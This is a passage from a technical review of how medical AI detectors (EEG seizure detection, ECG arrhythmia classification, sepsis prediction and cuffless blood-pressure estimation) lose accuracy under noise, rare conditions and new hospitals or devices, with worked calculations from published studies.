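The organisers compared their results with a 2021 study by Koren and colleagues of commercial seizure-detection software. In that study, Encevis 1.7 had an F1 score of 44.1%, and the commercial programs found 68 to 81% of seizures. If Encevis found a share in that range, its precision was about 30 to 33%, similar to SeizureTransformer's, and it found roughly twice as many seizures.

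The comparison is rough because Koren and colleagues used different patients and slightly more permissive scoring. The organisers conclude that research algorithms are approaching commercial ones and in some respects matching them. Their conclusion fits the earlier F1 score of 43% better than the current 32%. But research detectors have improved. Neureka, which won an earlier challenge, found only 12.4% of seizures with 1.44 false alarms a day, though on different data and with different scoring.

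Whether a detector is good enough depends on its purpose. SeizureTransformer misses too many seizures to be relied on as an alarm. A doctor reviewing a recording the next day might prefer HySEIZa v1, which found 60% of seizures and raised about 13 false alarms per day of EEG. Checking only the marked parts could take less time than reading the whole day, but the doctor would miss some seizures.

The challenge is now a permanent platform. According to EPFL's *SzCORE* page on GitHub, developers submit an algorithm as a software package, and the platform runs it on several datasets and publishes the scores.

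Researchers also use the rules in their own tests. *LookAroundNet* (Sverrisson and Guðmundsson, 2026) describes a detector that judges each 16-second stretch of EEG together with the 32 seconds before and after it, much as a doctor looks at the surrounding signal. The detector had a higher F1 score than SeizureTransformer on TUSZ and on the Siena collection of Italian hospital recordings. On SeizeIT1, a collection of long hospital recordings from Leuven, it found many more seizures than SeizureTransformer but had a lower event-based F1 score.

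Sverrisson and Guðmundsson also tested the detector on more than 132 days of recordings made in patients' homes. Home recordings are a demanding test because people move more and nobody is there to reattach an electrode. But they had trained the detector on other patients from the same collection, so the test does not show how well it would work with another company's equipment. Because the detector looks 32 seconds ahead in the recording, an alarm would also come at least half a minute late, so it suits later review better than emergencies.

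### Did noise cause the drop?

Several differences could explain the poor results on the Danish recordings. Some recordings came from portable devices that let patients move around, which may have added noise. The patients, the equipment and often the scoring rules also differed from those in the developers' own tests, and seizures were much rarer.

The organisers ran the openly available algorithms on other datasets with the same scoring rules. The results for two of these, EventNet and DynaSD, show how much scores depend on the choice of recordings. The table leaves out EventNet's score on TUSZ because EventNet was trained on that dataset.

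| Test set | Choice of recordings | Recording time per seizure | EventNet F1 | DynaSD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUSZ | Mostly short files likely to contain a seizure | 22 minutes | – | 35% |
| Siena | Selected files from hospital monitoring | 2.7 hours | 53% | 17% |
| Filadelfia | Continuous monitoring | 11 hours | 14% | 6% |
| SeizeIT1 | Continuous monitoring | 23 hours | 22% | 7% |

Both detectors scored higher on the selected recordings than on the continuous ones. EPFL notes that Temple's researchers picked the files for TUSZ partly with earlier seizure-detection software. TUSZ therefore probably contains too many seizures that such software detects easily.

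The algorithms also ranked more similarly on the two continuous datasets than on a selected dataset and a continuous one. The rank correlation with the Filadelfia results was 0.82 for SeizeIT1, 0.73 for Siena and 0.54 for TUSZ, where 1 would mean an identical order. A developer who chose an algorithm by its TUSZ score might therefore choose the wrong one for a monitoring ward.

SeizureTransformer had fewer false alarms a day in Denmark than on the TUSZ test patients, whereas ward noise that constantly set off alarms should have increased them. In Mohammadi and Zarei's test on the TUSZ patients, it found 57% of seizures with a precision of 69% and 16.7 false alarms a day. In Denmark it had 1.3 false alarms a day, but its precision was 29%. If seizures there had been as frequent as in the TUSZ test set, about 64 a day, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of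 about 95%. The rarity of seizures is therefore enough to explain the drop in SeizureTransformer's precision, although averaging by patient also lowered it.

The low agreement between the algorithms is weaker evidence against noise. For 91% of the false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the algorithms agreed, and the organisers conclude that most false alarms come from quirks of individual algorithms and not from artefacts that mislead all of them. But six of the 28 algorithms produced nearly three-quarters of the false alarms, and if the same artefact had triggered all six and no others, they would still be only 21% of the algorithms. The result rules out artefacts that fool nearly every algorithm as the main cause, but the weaker algorithms may still share some false alarms.

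Noise could also cause detectors to miss seizures. Mohammadi and Zarei added artificial disturbances to recordings and ran four trained detectors on them without retraining. One disturbance imitated a poor or drying electrode contact with a slow drift in voltage of up to 50, 100 or 200 microvolts. In the worst case, it reduced one detector's sensitivity from 57% to 6%. That detector's false alarms, which might have alerted staff to the problem, did not increase.

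The 57% matches SeizureTransformer's score on the clean TUSZ recordings. If this was the detector affected, its order of preprocessing may explain why. The detector divides each channel by its standard deviation before filtering out slow drift. A large drift increases the standard deviation, so the division makes the brain signal too small, and it stays that way after the filter removes the drift. Filtering first would avoid this.

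Measuring a detector's confidence would not reliably reveal the problem. Mohammadi and Zarei ran two of the detectors repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and checked how often the runs agreed. Agreement dropped in only a quarter of the cases where performance failed, and it rose when noise stopped a detector from raising alarms. The disturbances also delayed the alarm by up to 62 seconds for seizures that the detectors still found, a delay that SzCORE's event score would often not penalise.

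Poor electrode contact could therefore partly explain why SeizureTransformer apparently flagged nothing for about a third of the Danish patients. The cause could equally be seizures that look different from those in the training data, which is how the organisers explain the 15 patients whose seizures none of the top five algorithms found. Time of day provides an indirect check on the role of movement, because people move less at night. Of the seizures that most algorithms missed, 22.5% happened at night, compared with 27.8% of those that most found. The difference points towards movement as a cause, but it is small.

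For now, the rarity of seizures is the best-supported explanation for low precision. Missed seizures may come from unfamiliar patients, unfamiliar equipment or noise. To test whether noise is a cause, researchers would need signal-quality ratings for the Danish recordings to compare sensitivity in clean and noisy stretches from the same patient.

### A test set without seizure-free patients

The Danish dataset is also selective, since it includes only patients who had at least one seizure in hospital that was visible on both the EEG and the video. Monitoring wards also admit people who have no seizures during their stay, and any alarm a detector raises for them is false.

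Monitoring seizure-free patients as well could considerably lower a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real. At its average rates, SeizureTransformer would detect about 0.8 seizures and raise 1.3 false alarms per patient per day, so about 38% of its alarms would be real. If a ward also monitored an equal number of seizure-free patients for the same time, with the same rate of false alarms, the share would fall to about 23%.

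Requiring a visible seizure also makes sensitivity look better than it might be on an ordinary ward. Some seizures start deep in the brain and leave no recognisable trace on the scalp, and the standard electrodes cover the lower part of the brain poorly. The systematic review of clinical translation cites a 1982 study in which doctors added two electrodes near the temples and found that 43 of 98 epileptic abnormalities were strongest at one of them. All the algorithms in the challenge used the standard 19 electrodes, so a patient whose seizures appear mainly outside the area they cover would be harder to monitor and might never have entered the test set.

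## How much accuracy do ECG classifiers lose to noise and unreadable recordings?

ECG researchers can isolate the effect of noise by adding a known amount of it to recordings whose diagnosis they already know, which was not possible in the Danish seizure challenge. In these tests, accuracy falls by less than one point to more than fifty. The loss is smallest for models that were trained on noisy recordings and read several leads, and largest for models that read one noisy lead.

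Software on real wearables often gives no result, which these tests don't account for. The patients who get no result are not always a random sample.

### Adding a known amount of noise

Most researchers take their noise from the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database, which contains half-hour recordings of slow baseline drift, muscle activity and electrode motion. Electrode motion is the hardest to remove. Boulanger notes in *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (2026) that movement often produces the same frequencies as the diagnostically useful parts of the ECG, so a filter that removes the noise also removes those parts.

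To reach a chosen SNR, the researcher multiplies the noise by a factor α before adding it to the ECG. Multiplying by α changes the power of the noise by α², which gives

α = √[*P*(signal) / (*P*(noise) · 10^(SNR/10))].

Suppose the ECG has an average power of 0.04 mV² and the noise recording 0.01 mV². For an SNR of 6 dB, 10^0.6 is about 3.98, so the scaling factor α is √(0.04 / (0.01 × 3.98)), or about 1, and the researcher adds the noise unchanged. For 24 dB, α is about 0.13. For −6 dB, α is about 4, which gives the noise four times the power of the ECG. Each 6 dB drop in SNR roughly doubles the height of the added noise.

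The same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can represent different amounts of noise, depending on how a study measures the signal. Li and colleagues calculate the signal's power over each ten-second segment, while Ibrahim and colleagues follow a PhysioNet convention based on the height of the QRS complexes. Because these complexes are tall but brief, the PhysioNet convention usually gives a higher SNR for the same noise.

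Some researchers instead simulate noise, using random numbers for electrical hiss or a sine wave for drift. Simulated noise is easy to reproduce exactly, but it is simpler than the artefacts caused by a person moving.

### Small losses, and what keeps them small

Li and colleagues built DeepArrhythmia, which gives a language model the ECG signal, a picture of it and measurements such as the intervals between beats. They tested it on 400 ten-second MIT-BIH segments, chosen to over-represent rare beats, and added either random noise or baseline drift. Micro-F1 mostly reflects performance on the common classes.

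| SNR | Micro-F1, random noise | Macro-F1, random noise | Micro-F1, drift | Macro-F1, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.848 | 0.561 |
| 24 dB | 0.846 | 0.553 | 0.848 | 0.563 |
| 18 dB | 0.849 | 0.564 | 0.847 | 0.557 |
| 12 dB | 0.841 | 0.541 | 0.844 | 0.548 |
| 6 dB | 0.820 | 0.487 | 0.843 | 0.541 |

Baseline drift had little effect on accuracy because the system filters it out before classifying. Random noise lowered micro-F1 by less than one point at signal-to-noise ratios down to 12 dB, but at 6 dB it lowered macro-F1 by 7.4 points. The F1 score for early beats from the lower chambers, which the system recognises by their shape, fell from 0.848 to 0.755, while the score for normal beats fell only from 0.916 to 0.899.

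These losses are probably underestimates, because Li and colleagues kept the heartbeat positions and the intervals between beats from the clean recording. In practice, noise would also mislead the software that finds the beats. When they tested that effect separately on the same segments by moving the heartbeat marks 6 to 30 samples (17 to 83 milliseconds), the F1 score for the affected early beats from the upper chambers fell by 0.256. Kim's classifier tolerated shifts of up to 25 milliseconds, so only larger timing errors may be harmful.

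False beat marks reduced performance more. Inserting one between two real beats lowered the F1 score for true early beats from the upper chambers by 0.302, and the system labelled 63.4% of the false beats as abnormal. Noise that looks like a heartbeat can therefore cause a false alarm.

Errors from noise are common on wearables. *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026), a review of wearable ECG systems, describes a 2020 ECG armband study by Reljin and colleagues, whose network for cleaning the signal raised the accuracy of heartbeat detection from 61% to 92%. Few studies check whether cleaner signals lead to fewer false alerts.

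TolerantECG lost even less accuracy under much heavier noise. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *TolerantECG*, trained the model on about 800,000 hospital ECGs, partly by teaching it to produce similar internal representations of clean and corrupted versions of the same recording. They then added real artefacts at SNRs between −10 and 0 dB, which made the noise at least as powerful as the ECG. The table compares TolerantECG with MERL, an earlier model trained on ECGs and their written reports. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve.

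| Model and test set | AUROC, clean | AUROC, noisy | Average precision, clean | Average precision, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TolerantECG, PTB-XL (71 labels) | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.340 | 0.327 |
| TolerantECG, MIT-BIH | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.966 |
| MERL, MIT-BIH | 0.926 | 0.893 | 0.846 | 0.732 |

MERL lost 3.3 points of AUROC but 11.4 points of average precision, so reporting only AUROC would make the loss look small.

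The test was easier than the decibel figures suggest. Nguyen and colleagues added noise to each lead with a probability of one half, so about six of the twelve PTB-XL leads stayed clean on average, whereas a watch records only one lead. They also fine-tuned every model on noisy copies of the training data, and the artefacts in training and testing came from the same half-hour recordings. The result shows that a model can learn to cope with noise it was trained on, using the leads that remain clean.

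### Large losses on a single lead

Boulanger tested the harder case of a single ECG lead, with electrode-motion noise added to every heartbeat. The model had to tell normal beats from abnormal ones in MIT-BIH. One version trained with almost no noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 dB only. Another trained at 24, 12 and 6 dB, and a third also received a signal from a motion sensor.

| SNR in the test | Trained at 24 dB only | Trained with noise, ECG only | Trained with noise, ECG and motion signal |
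|---|---|---|---|
| 24 dB | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| 0 dB | 65% | 63.8% | 95.0% |
| −6 dB | 42% | 47.2% | 88.2% |

A program that called every beat normal would be right on about 68% of the beats in Boulanger's dataset. At 0 dB, both the lightly trained model and the ECG-only model did worse than that. Training with noise did not help the ECG-only model much at noise levels beyond those it was trained on.

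The last column is weaker evidence. MIT-BIH has no motion sensor, so Boulanger generated the motion signal from the noise level. At any given noise level, the simulated motion is of the same kind for normal and abnormal beats, so it cannot help tell them apart. Yet adding it raised AUROC at −6 dB from 0.600 to 0.926, which is hard to explain. The data split also raises doubts. Boulanger describes splitting the data by recording, but the three sets contain almost exactly 70%, 15% and 15% of the beats, which would be an unlikely coincidence because recordings contain different numbers of beats. If beats from one patient ended up in both the training and test sets, all the scores in the table are too high.

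### Why artificial noise is a weak stand-in for wear

In one experiment, adding noise improved the result. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From one to twelve*, trained a network called TONet to estimate the other eleven leads of a hospital ECG from the single lead that a smartwatch typically records. They scored the estimates by their correlation with the true leads, where 1 is a perfect match. This correlation does not measure diagnostic accuracy, but noise affects it in a similar way.

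| Added disturbance | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.673 |
| Random noise, 10 dB | 0.686 |
| Random noise, 5 dB | 0.674 |
| Random noise, 0 dB | 0.611 |
| Weak sine-wave drift | 0.705 |
| Strong sine-wave drift | 0.617 |

Hu and colleagues do not explain the small, unexpected gains in the estimate, but the results show that the network can largely ignore mild artificial noise. Random noise is equally strong throughout the recording and a sine wave repeats at a single frequency, whereas artefacts from real wear come in bursts, change shape as the person moves and sometimes resemble a heartbeat. An electrode can also lose contact, which leaves no heartbeat to recover. Hu and colleagues say that their simulated disturbances cannot replace tests on real wearable recordings.

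Researchers can avoid adding artificial noise by grading recordings on the noise they already contain. Han, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection*, trained a network to reconstruct clean ECGs, then measured the noise in a recording by how much the network's reconstruction differed from the original. They also trained a separate classifier to tell atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm on 9,905 hospital recordings. Its accuracy fell steadily as the measured noise increased.

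Noise may not explain the whole decline. In PTB-XL, Han and colleagues found that clean recordings of abnormal hearts received lower quality scores than clean recordings of normal hearts. If the same happened here, the low-quality group contained more atrial fibrillation, and the classifier may have done worse on that group partly because its cases were harder to classify. Comparing accuracy across quality levels separately for each rhythm would test this.

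Human labels of signal quality are unreliable. Han and colleagues found PTB-XL recordings that were labelled noisy but looked clean, and others that were labelled clean but had obvious artefacts. A single quality score for a whole recording can also hide a short disturbance.

### Taking the severity from real recordings

Ibrahim and colleagues found a compromise between realistic noise and known diagnoses. They used recordings from people going about their daily lives, in which experts had marked the stretches unfit for analysis. Software separated the heartbeat from the noise in those stretches and estimated each one's signal-to-noise ratio, giving a distribution of ratios for unreadable signal.

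The researchers then added electrode motion noise to about 16.5% of the PTB-XL recordings, the same share as the unreadable windows in the daily-life test data. For each of these recordings, they drew a severity from the distribution and added noise at that level to a random stretch of one to ten seconds. The noise was therefore as frequent and as severe as in the daily-life data, and every recording kept its diagnosis.

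The shape of the noise still came from the Noise Stress Test Database, and the researchers reused its two channels across all twelve leads. The severity estimates are also least certain for the worst stretches, where the software has to infer the shape of the heartbeat. Even so, this method predicts performance in practice better than testing at a fixed list of decibel levels, because a score at 6 dB is of little use unless one knows how often that level occurs.

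### A gate that refuses bad recordings

A signal-quality gate prevents many wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a small network only on acceptable recordings and put it in front of a classifier to refuse recordings unlike those. They counted a decision as correct if the system accepted a usable recording and got all four diagnostic labels right, or if it refused a recording with added noise or a disease absent from training.

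The gate raised the share of correct decisions by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points. The share fell again when the gate was too strict, because it began rejecting recordings that the classifier would have read correctly. Part of the gain comes from the scoring rule, which counts any answer on a noisy recording as wrong, even if the diagnosis is right. The researchers also picked the best strictness using the test data, which they acknowledge favours the gate.

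In separate tests, their gates detected unreadable recordings with an AUROC of about 0.97 to 0.99, but diseases absent from training with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.81.

Gates can also misclassify signs of disease as noise. Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment*, trained a gate on recordings from 24 people, 21 of whom had atrial fibrillation. On 1,602 clips labelled by cardiologists, it caught 97.3% of the noisy ones and passed 90.7% of the readable ones. They then tested it on 10,247 hospital ECGs that they describe as clean, so a perfect gate would pass them all.

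| Rhythm | Recordings | Share the gate passed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow but otherwise normal | 3,889 | 92.7% |
| Normal | 1,826 | 91.0% |
| Fast but otherwise normal | 1,568 | 83.2% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,780 | 65.8% |
| Atrial flutter | 445 | 62.9% |
| Other fast rhythms from above the lower chambers | 587 | 58.8% |

Overall coverage was 82.6%, but this average does not show the difference between patients. If a classifier detected 95% of the atrial fibrillation that passed this gate, the whole system would detect only 62.5% of it (0.658 × 0.95), which is the lower limit derived earlier for discarded recordings.

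Of the 1,779 recordings that the gate refused, 34% showed atrial fibrillation, compared with 14% of those it passed. Some of the refused recordings may have been noisy, since clean labels are unreliable, but noise could explain this gap only if it were far more common in patients with atrial fibrillation. A more likely cause is the way Mao and colleagues made their training labels, which involved matching each recording against a template of a regular heartbeat. They had adjusted the method for atrial fibrillation, but the problem remained.

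Developers of a gate should therefore report its coverage for each diagnosis. They could also train it on more abnormal rhythms, or treat repeated rejections as a reason for a hospital ECG.

### Inconclusive smartwatch tracings

Smartwatch ECG apps classify a short tracing, recorded when the wearer touches the watch, as atrial fibrillation, normal rhythm or inconclusive. A 2025 meta-analysis by Iqhrammullah and colleagues, cited by El-Medany and colleagues, pooled studies of several manufacturers' watches and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94% for atrial fibrillation. The results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one watch.

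The meaning of such a figure depends on how the researchers counted inconclusive tracings. Suppose 86% and 94% describe only conclusive tracings, and that inconclusive results are equally common in people with and without atrial fibrillation. If inconclusive tracings count as missed cases, sensitivity falls in proportion to their share of all tracings. If everyone with an inconclusive tracing sees a doctor, sensitivity rises slightly but specificity falls steeply.

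| Inconclusive tracings | Sensitivity if they count as missed | Sensitivity if they count as alarms | Specificity if they count as alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 94.0% |
| 10% | 77.4% | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 88.8% | 75.2% |
| 30% | 60.2% | 90.2% | 65.8% |

When 20% of tracings are inconclusive, ignoring them means missing nearly a third of atrial fibrillation cases. Sending all the inconclusive tracings to a doctor would be expensive where the condition is rare. If 1% of users have it, about 13% of definite alarms are correct, and counting inconclusive tracings as alarms lowers that to 3.5%.

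The assumption of equal shares is probably generous. If a watch rejected atrial fibrillation recordings as often as Mao and colleagues' gate did, its 86% sensitivity on definite answers would fall to 57% over all cases.

Repeating the tracing helps only if the cause was temporary. If movement caused the inconclusive results and each attempt were independent, a second try would cut the inconclusive share from 20% to 4% and raise sensitivity from 68.8% to 82.6%. A second try would not help if the patient's own rhythm made the result inconclusive. Studies should report how many people still had no conclusive result after a repeat, separately for those with and without the condition.

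### False alarms in people who are moving

Healthy volunteers provide a clean test of false alarms, because any arrhythmia the software reports must be wrong. Boulanger uses the ScientISST MOVE dataset, in which 20 volunteers with normal rhythms sat, stood, walked at two speeds, ran and cycled while wearing an ECG and a motion sensor. The motion signal is real, so this is a better test than the simulated one.

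The dataset is also short, totaling two to four hours, because each activity lasted only one or two minutes. Even if a detector raised no alarms in three hours, its true rate could plausibly be as high as one an hour, or 24 a day, because a detector with that rate would raise none in three hours about 5% of the time. The dataset is enough to identify a bad detector, but it is too small to show that a detector raises few enough alarms to be worn all day.

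The software classifies every beat, and Boulanger gives its false-positive rate as 0.09%. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so the software would raise about 90 false alarms a day unless it required several abnormal beats before each alarm.

According to El-Medany and colleagues, quality filters for handheld and portable ECGs reduce false alerts for atrial fibrillation by only about 22 to 25%. Alerts can lead to medical visits and tests. In the Apple Heart Study, where a pulse sensor rather than an ECG triggered the notifications, few participants received one, but more than half of those who did contacted a healthcare provider, and doctors advised over a third to have further tests. In a Mayo Clinic evaluation of patients who came in after an abnormal pulse alert from their watch, most had tests but only a minority received a diagnosis that required action.

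### Wearable algorithms that held up

Some algorithms have worked well on recordings from the intended device. El-Medany and colleagues describe several designed to detect a weak heartbeat, in which the main pumping chamber ejects 40% or less of its blood.

In a 2022 study by Attia and colleagues, patients recorded Apple Watch ECGs away from the clinic and sent them in. The algorithm reached an AUROC of 0.885 (confidence interval 0.823 to 0.946), but only 421 participants had a suitable tracing close enough in time to a heart scan, and only 16 of them had the target condition. Bachtiger and colleagues, also in 2022, tested 1,050 patients at several centres with a digital stethoscope that records one ECG lead. The AUROC was 0.85 at the best position on the chest, with a narrower interval of 0.81 to 0.89.

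These results show that a single lead from a portable device can carry enough information for a useful algorithm. They are consistent with the large losses in the single-lead noise tests because these recordings were made under easier conditions. A patient who records a tracing on purpose can sit still and try again, and a clinician can reposition a stethoscope, whereas a patch worn all day records through whatever movement occurs.

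A classifier whose AUROC holds up can still have low precision. Guo and colleagues tested a stethoscope algorithm that combines ECG and heart sounds on 2,960 patients. It had a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 78.3%, and 98.0% of patients with a negative result were free of the condition. These figures imply that about 6.6% of the patients had the condition and that only about one positive result in five was correct. That may be acceptable for deciding who gets a heart scan, but most patients in such studies were having a scan anyway, and precision would be lower among healthier people.

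## How much is lost when the hospital, the device or the patients change?

Even a noise-free recording can come from a hospital, device or group of patients not represented in the model's training data. Scores usually fall when this happens, and the average loss in the tests below ranges from almost nothing to nearly half.

Performance can fall for several reasons. The disease may look different in the signal because the new hospital's amplifier filters more strongly, its staff place the electrodes a little higher, or its patients have stiffer arteries. Fixing this usually takes new training data.

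Hospitals may also label similar signals differently. Cardiologists usually define first-degree heart block, a delay in conduction from the upper to the lower chambers, as a gap of more than 200 milliseconds between the start of the P wave and the start of the QRS complex. One hospital may record it whenever the gap exceeds that threshold, and another only when a doctor thinks it matters. A model trained on the first hospital's labels will score lower at the second even if it reads every trace correctly.

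Finally, the disease may be rarer or more common among the new patients, which changes precision and F1 but not AUROC. Unlike the other losses, this one can be corrected for by recalculating both metrics at the new prevalence.

### Twelve-lead ECGs from other hospitals

*HeartBeatAI* includes a leave-one-dataset-out test on four public collections: PTB-XL from Germany, CPSC2018 and Chapman from China, and Georgia from the United States. The researchers reduced the labels to seven: normal, atrial fibrillation, early beats from the upper chambers, early beats from the lower chambers, first-degree block, and blocks of the left and right conduction branches. They compared their network with a plain one and with one that also passes features from its early layers to the classifier. The table gives macro-F1 and leaves out Chapman, which has only two of the seven labels.

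| Test collection | Network | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC2018 | Plain | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| CPSC2018 | Multi-layer | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| CPSC2018 | Proposed | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Georgia | Plain | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Georgia | Multi-layer | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Georgia | Proposed | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| PTB-XL | Plain | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| PTB-XL | Multi-layer | 0.68 | 0.45 |
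| PTB-XL | Proposed | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The proposed network's score fell by 0.33 on PTB-XL, 0.23 on CPSC2018 and 0.14 on Georgia, but the two simpler networks did better on Georgia when they had trained on the other collections. Georgia has only 17 recordings with early beats from the lower chambers, and a 70% training share would include about 12 of them, while the other collections supply more than 2,000. A leave-one-dataset-out score therefore combines the loss from testing on unfamiliar data with the gain from training on more data, and the loss alone may be larger than the table shows.

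The proposed network uses MixStyle, which blends the average level and spread of its internal features between recordings to keep it from relying on one hospital's typical values. It scored best when CPSC2018 was the left-out dataset, but the multi-layer network without MixStyle scored 0.02 to 0.03 higher on Georgia and PTB-XL. Differences that small are about as large as the variation between training runs.

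Detection of atrial fibrillation transferred well. On Georgia, the proposed network's F1 score for it was 0.84 after training there and 0.76 after training elsewhere. On CPSC2018, when that dataset was left out of training, the score was also 0.84. The researchers attribute this to the irregular spacing of the beats, which looks the same on any machine. Detection of early beats, which a model has to recognise partly by their shape, transferred much less well. The F1 score for early beats from the lower chambers fell to about 0.03 on Georgia.

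The rarity of the label alone could account for much of that drop. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the recordings with early beats from the lower chambers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Its F1 score would be 0.84 on CPSC2018, where 971 of 6,250 recordings have the label, 0.75 on PTB-XL, and 0.17 on Georgia, where only 17 of 6,676 do. If it wrongly flagged 13% of the others, its score on Georgia would be 0.03. The label still counts for a seventh of Georgia's macro-F1.

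A model's probabilities also need correcting when a condition becomes rarer. If the signals and the labelling habits stay the same and only the prevalence changes, from *p* to *q*, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × [*q*/(1 − *q*)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)].

Early beats from the lower chambers appear in 5.9% of the recordings in the other three collections but only 0.25% in Georgia, so the odds of the diagnosis are about 25 times lower there. When the model gives a Georgia recording a 50% probability, the corrected figure is about 4%, and the model's output would have to reach 96% before the diagnosis was more likely than not. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can apply this correction without retraining the model.

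Prevalence cannot fully explain the results on PTB-XL. The proposed network's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 62.0%, although a program that called every recording normal would have reached 79%. The network made about 7,600 errors, but only about 4,200 recordings are abnormal, so it must have labeled at least 3,400 of the normal recordings, more than a fifth, as abnormal. This is evidence against the researchers' description of a network that falls back on "normal" when the data are unfamiliar. The most visible confusion was between first-degree block and normal, and the researchers suspect that the collections define blocks differently. Settling this would require one group of cardiologists to relabel a sample from each collection.

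The PhysioNet challenges of 2020 and 2021 examined the same question on a larger scale, using test recordings that the competitors never received. *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* (Perez Alday and colleagues, 2020) describes the first challenge, which used 66,361 recordings from six hospital systems in four countries. The organisers scaled the score so that a perfect system got 1 and a system that always answered "normal" got 0. The winner scored 0.533 on the hidden test data, where the stronger entries typically lost around 10% of their score. In the second challenge, teams had to diagnose from sets of leads ranging from all twelve to only two. *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ECGs using heterogeneous labels and populations* (Reyna and colleagues, 2022) reports that scores differed more between test databases, which came from different hospitals, than between sets of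 leads.

Models that classify single heartbeats also lose accuracy on data from a new source. In *TransECG-SSL*, Ayyub, Haider and colleagues (2026) used one Holter collection, without labels, to train an encoder, the part of a network that turns a heartbeat into a list of features. They then froze the encoder, fitted a simple classifier on labelled beats from MIT-BIH, INCART or SVDB, and tested it on other patients. Balanced accuracy was lower when the encoder came from a different collection than when it came from the same one. This is a mild test, because the classifier still received labelled beats from the target collection, so differences in labelling and prevalence were less likely to lower accuracy.

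Balanced accuracy can depend heavily on a few examples when a class is very rare. Ayyub and colleagues kept five classes for INCART, although its test set contains only two beats of the unknown class, so each of those beats is worth 10 percentage points of balanced accuracy. They checked the effect of this class separately, and readers should look for the same check whenever a score averages over very rare classes.

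### Sepsis alarms at other hospitals

The company Epic sells hospital record software with a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, the best-known outside test of a hospital prediction model. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

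At the hospital's alarm threshold, the model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of its alarms were correct. Low prevalence explains part of the poor precision but none of the fall in AUROC. Differences in how sepsis was labeled may account for some of that fall. No single test identifies sepsis, and a definition based on billing codes selects different patients and gives different onset times than one based on blood tests and organ function.

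The same software can also perform differently at hospitals with the same owner. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US*, Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and patients had more additional illnesses. Higher prevalence does not by itself make a model worse, so the more likely cause is that very ill patients without sepsis resemble patients with it.

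In *Predicting sepsis using deep learning across international sites*, Moor and colleagues (2023) trained models on several intensive-care databases at once. The data came from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and the study applied one definition of sepsis to all of it, which removes much of the difference in labels. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the hospitals whose data a model was trained on and 0.76 at the others. Further training on 10% of the new site's patients raised it to 0.81, recovering about half of the loss.

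In *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction Models in the ICU*, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. Moving a model to another hospital lowered AUROC by as much as 0.20. Training on several databases reduced this drop, and the combined models performed about as well as the best single-hospital model. Training methods designed to help models generalise made no noticeable difference, which agrees with MixStyle's weak results on ECGs.

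### Blood pressure in people the model has not met

Estimating blood pressure without a cuff is hard because the link between signal and pressure varies from person to person. The same pulse wave can accompany different pressures in a stiff artery and an elastic one. Most devices therefore calibrate the model to the user's readings from a cuff or another reference instrument.

*A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (Ha, Shiromizu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ring with eight electrodes that passes a weak current through the finger and measures how blood flow changes its electrical resistance. The researchers recorded 96 healthy volunteers, aged 28 on average, at rest, while straining against a closed airway and during a cold stimulus, both of which change blood pressure. For the main result, they split each person's data nine to one into training and test parts, then pooled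 the data across people. The average error was 4.7 mmHg for systolic pressure, the peak of each beat, and 3.4 mmHg for diastolic pressure, the low point between beats.

The volunteers' systolic pressures had a standard deviation of 15.2 mmHg. If the pressures followed a bell curve, guessing the average every time would give an error of about 12 mmHg, so an error of 4.7 mmHg is a real improvement. But the models had trained on data from every person in the test. Every model did worse on people it had not trained on, regardless of its network design or whether it received the raw measurements or images reconstructed from them.

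Ha and colleagues then measured how much the blood pressures in one dataset differed from those in another, which they call the label gap. The gap between the training data and the new people was about 2.6 times the usual gap between training and test data. A model trained on few high pressures tends to give estimates too close to the middle of the range, so someone at 170 mmHg would get a reading that was too low. Patients with high blood pressure most need an accurate reading.

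The label gap is probably not the only cause. Among models built for a single person, the simplest had larger errors when the gap was larger (correlations of 0.44 to 0.61), but the best design, a network with transformer layers, did not. The researchers conclude that this network needs data from more people. Their 225 hours of recordings are a small dataset compared with industry collections that cover hundreds of thousands of users.

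Personal models also become less accurate over time. Five volunteers returned after 3 to 12 months and wore the ring on several days. Without recalibration, a linear model's error over the whole pressure wave grew from 12.3 to 33.5 mmHg in five days, while the transformer model's grew only from 12.2 to 13.4. Ha and colleagues present this as robustness, and the transformer model was far steadier. But most of its loss of accuracy came before the first of those days. In the original sessions, the best personal models had an error of about 4.5 mmHg across all volunteers. On the third later day, the same design had an error of 11.1 mmHg in the five who returned.

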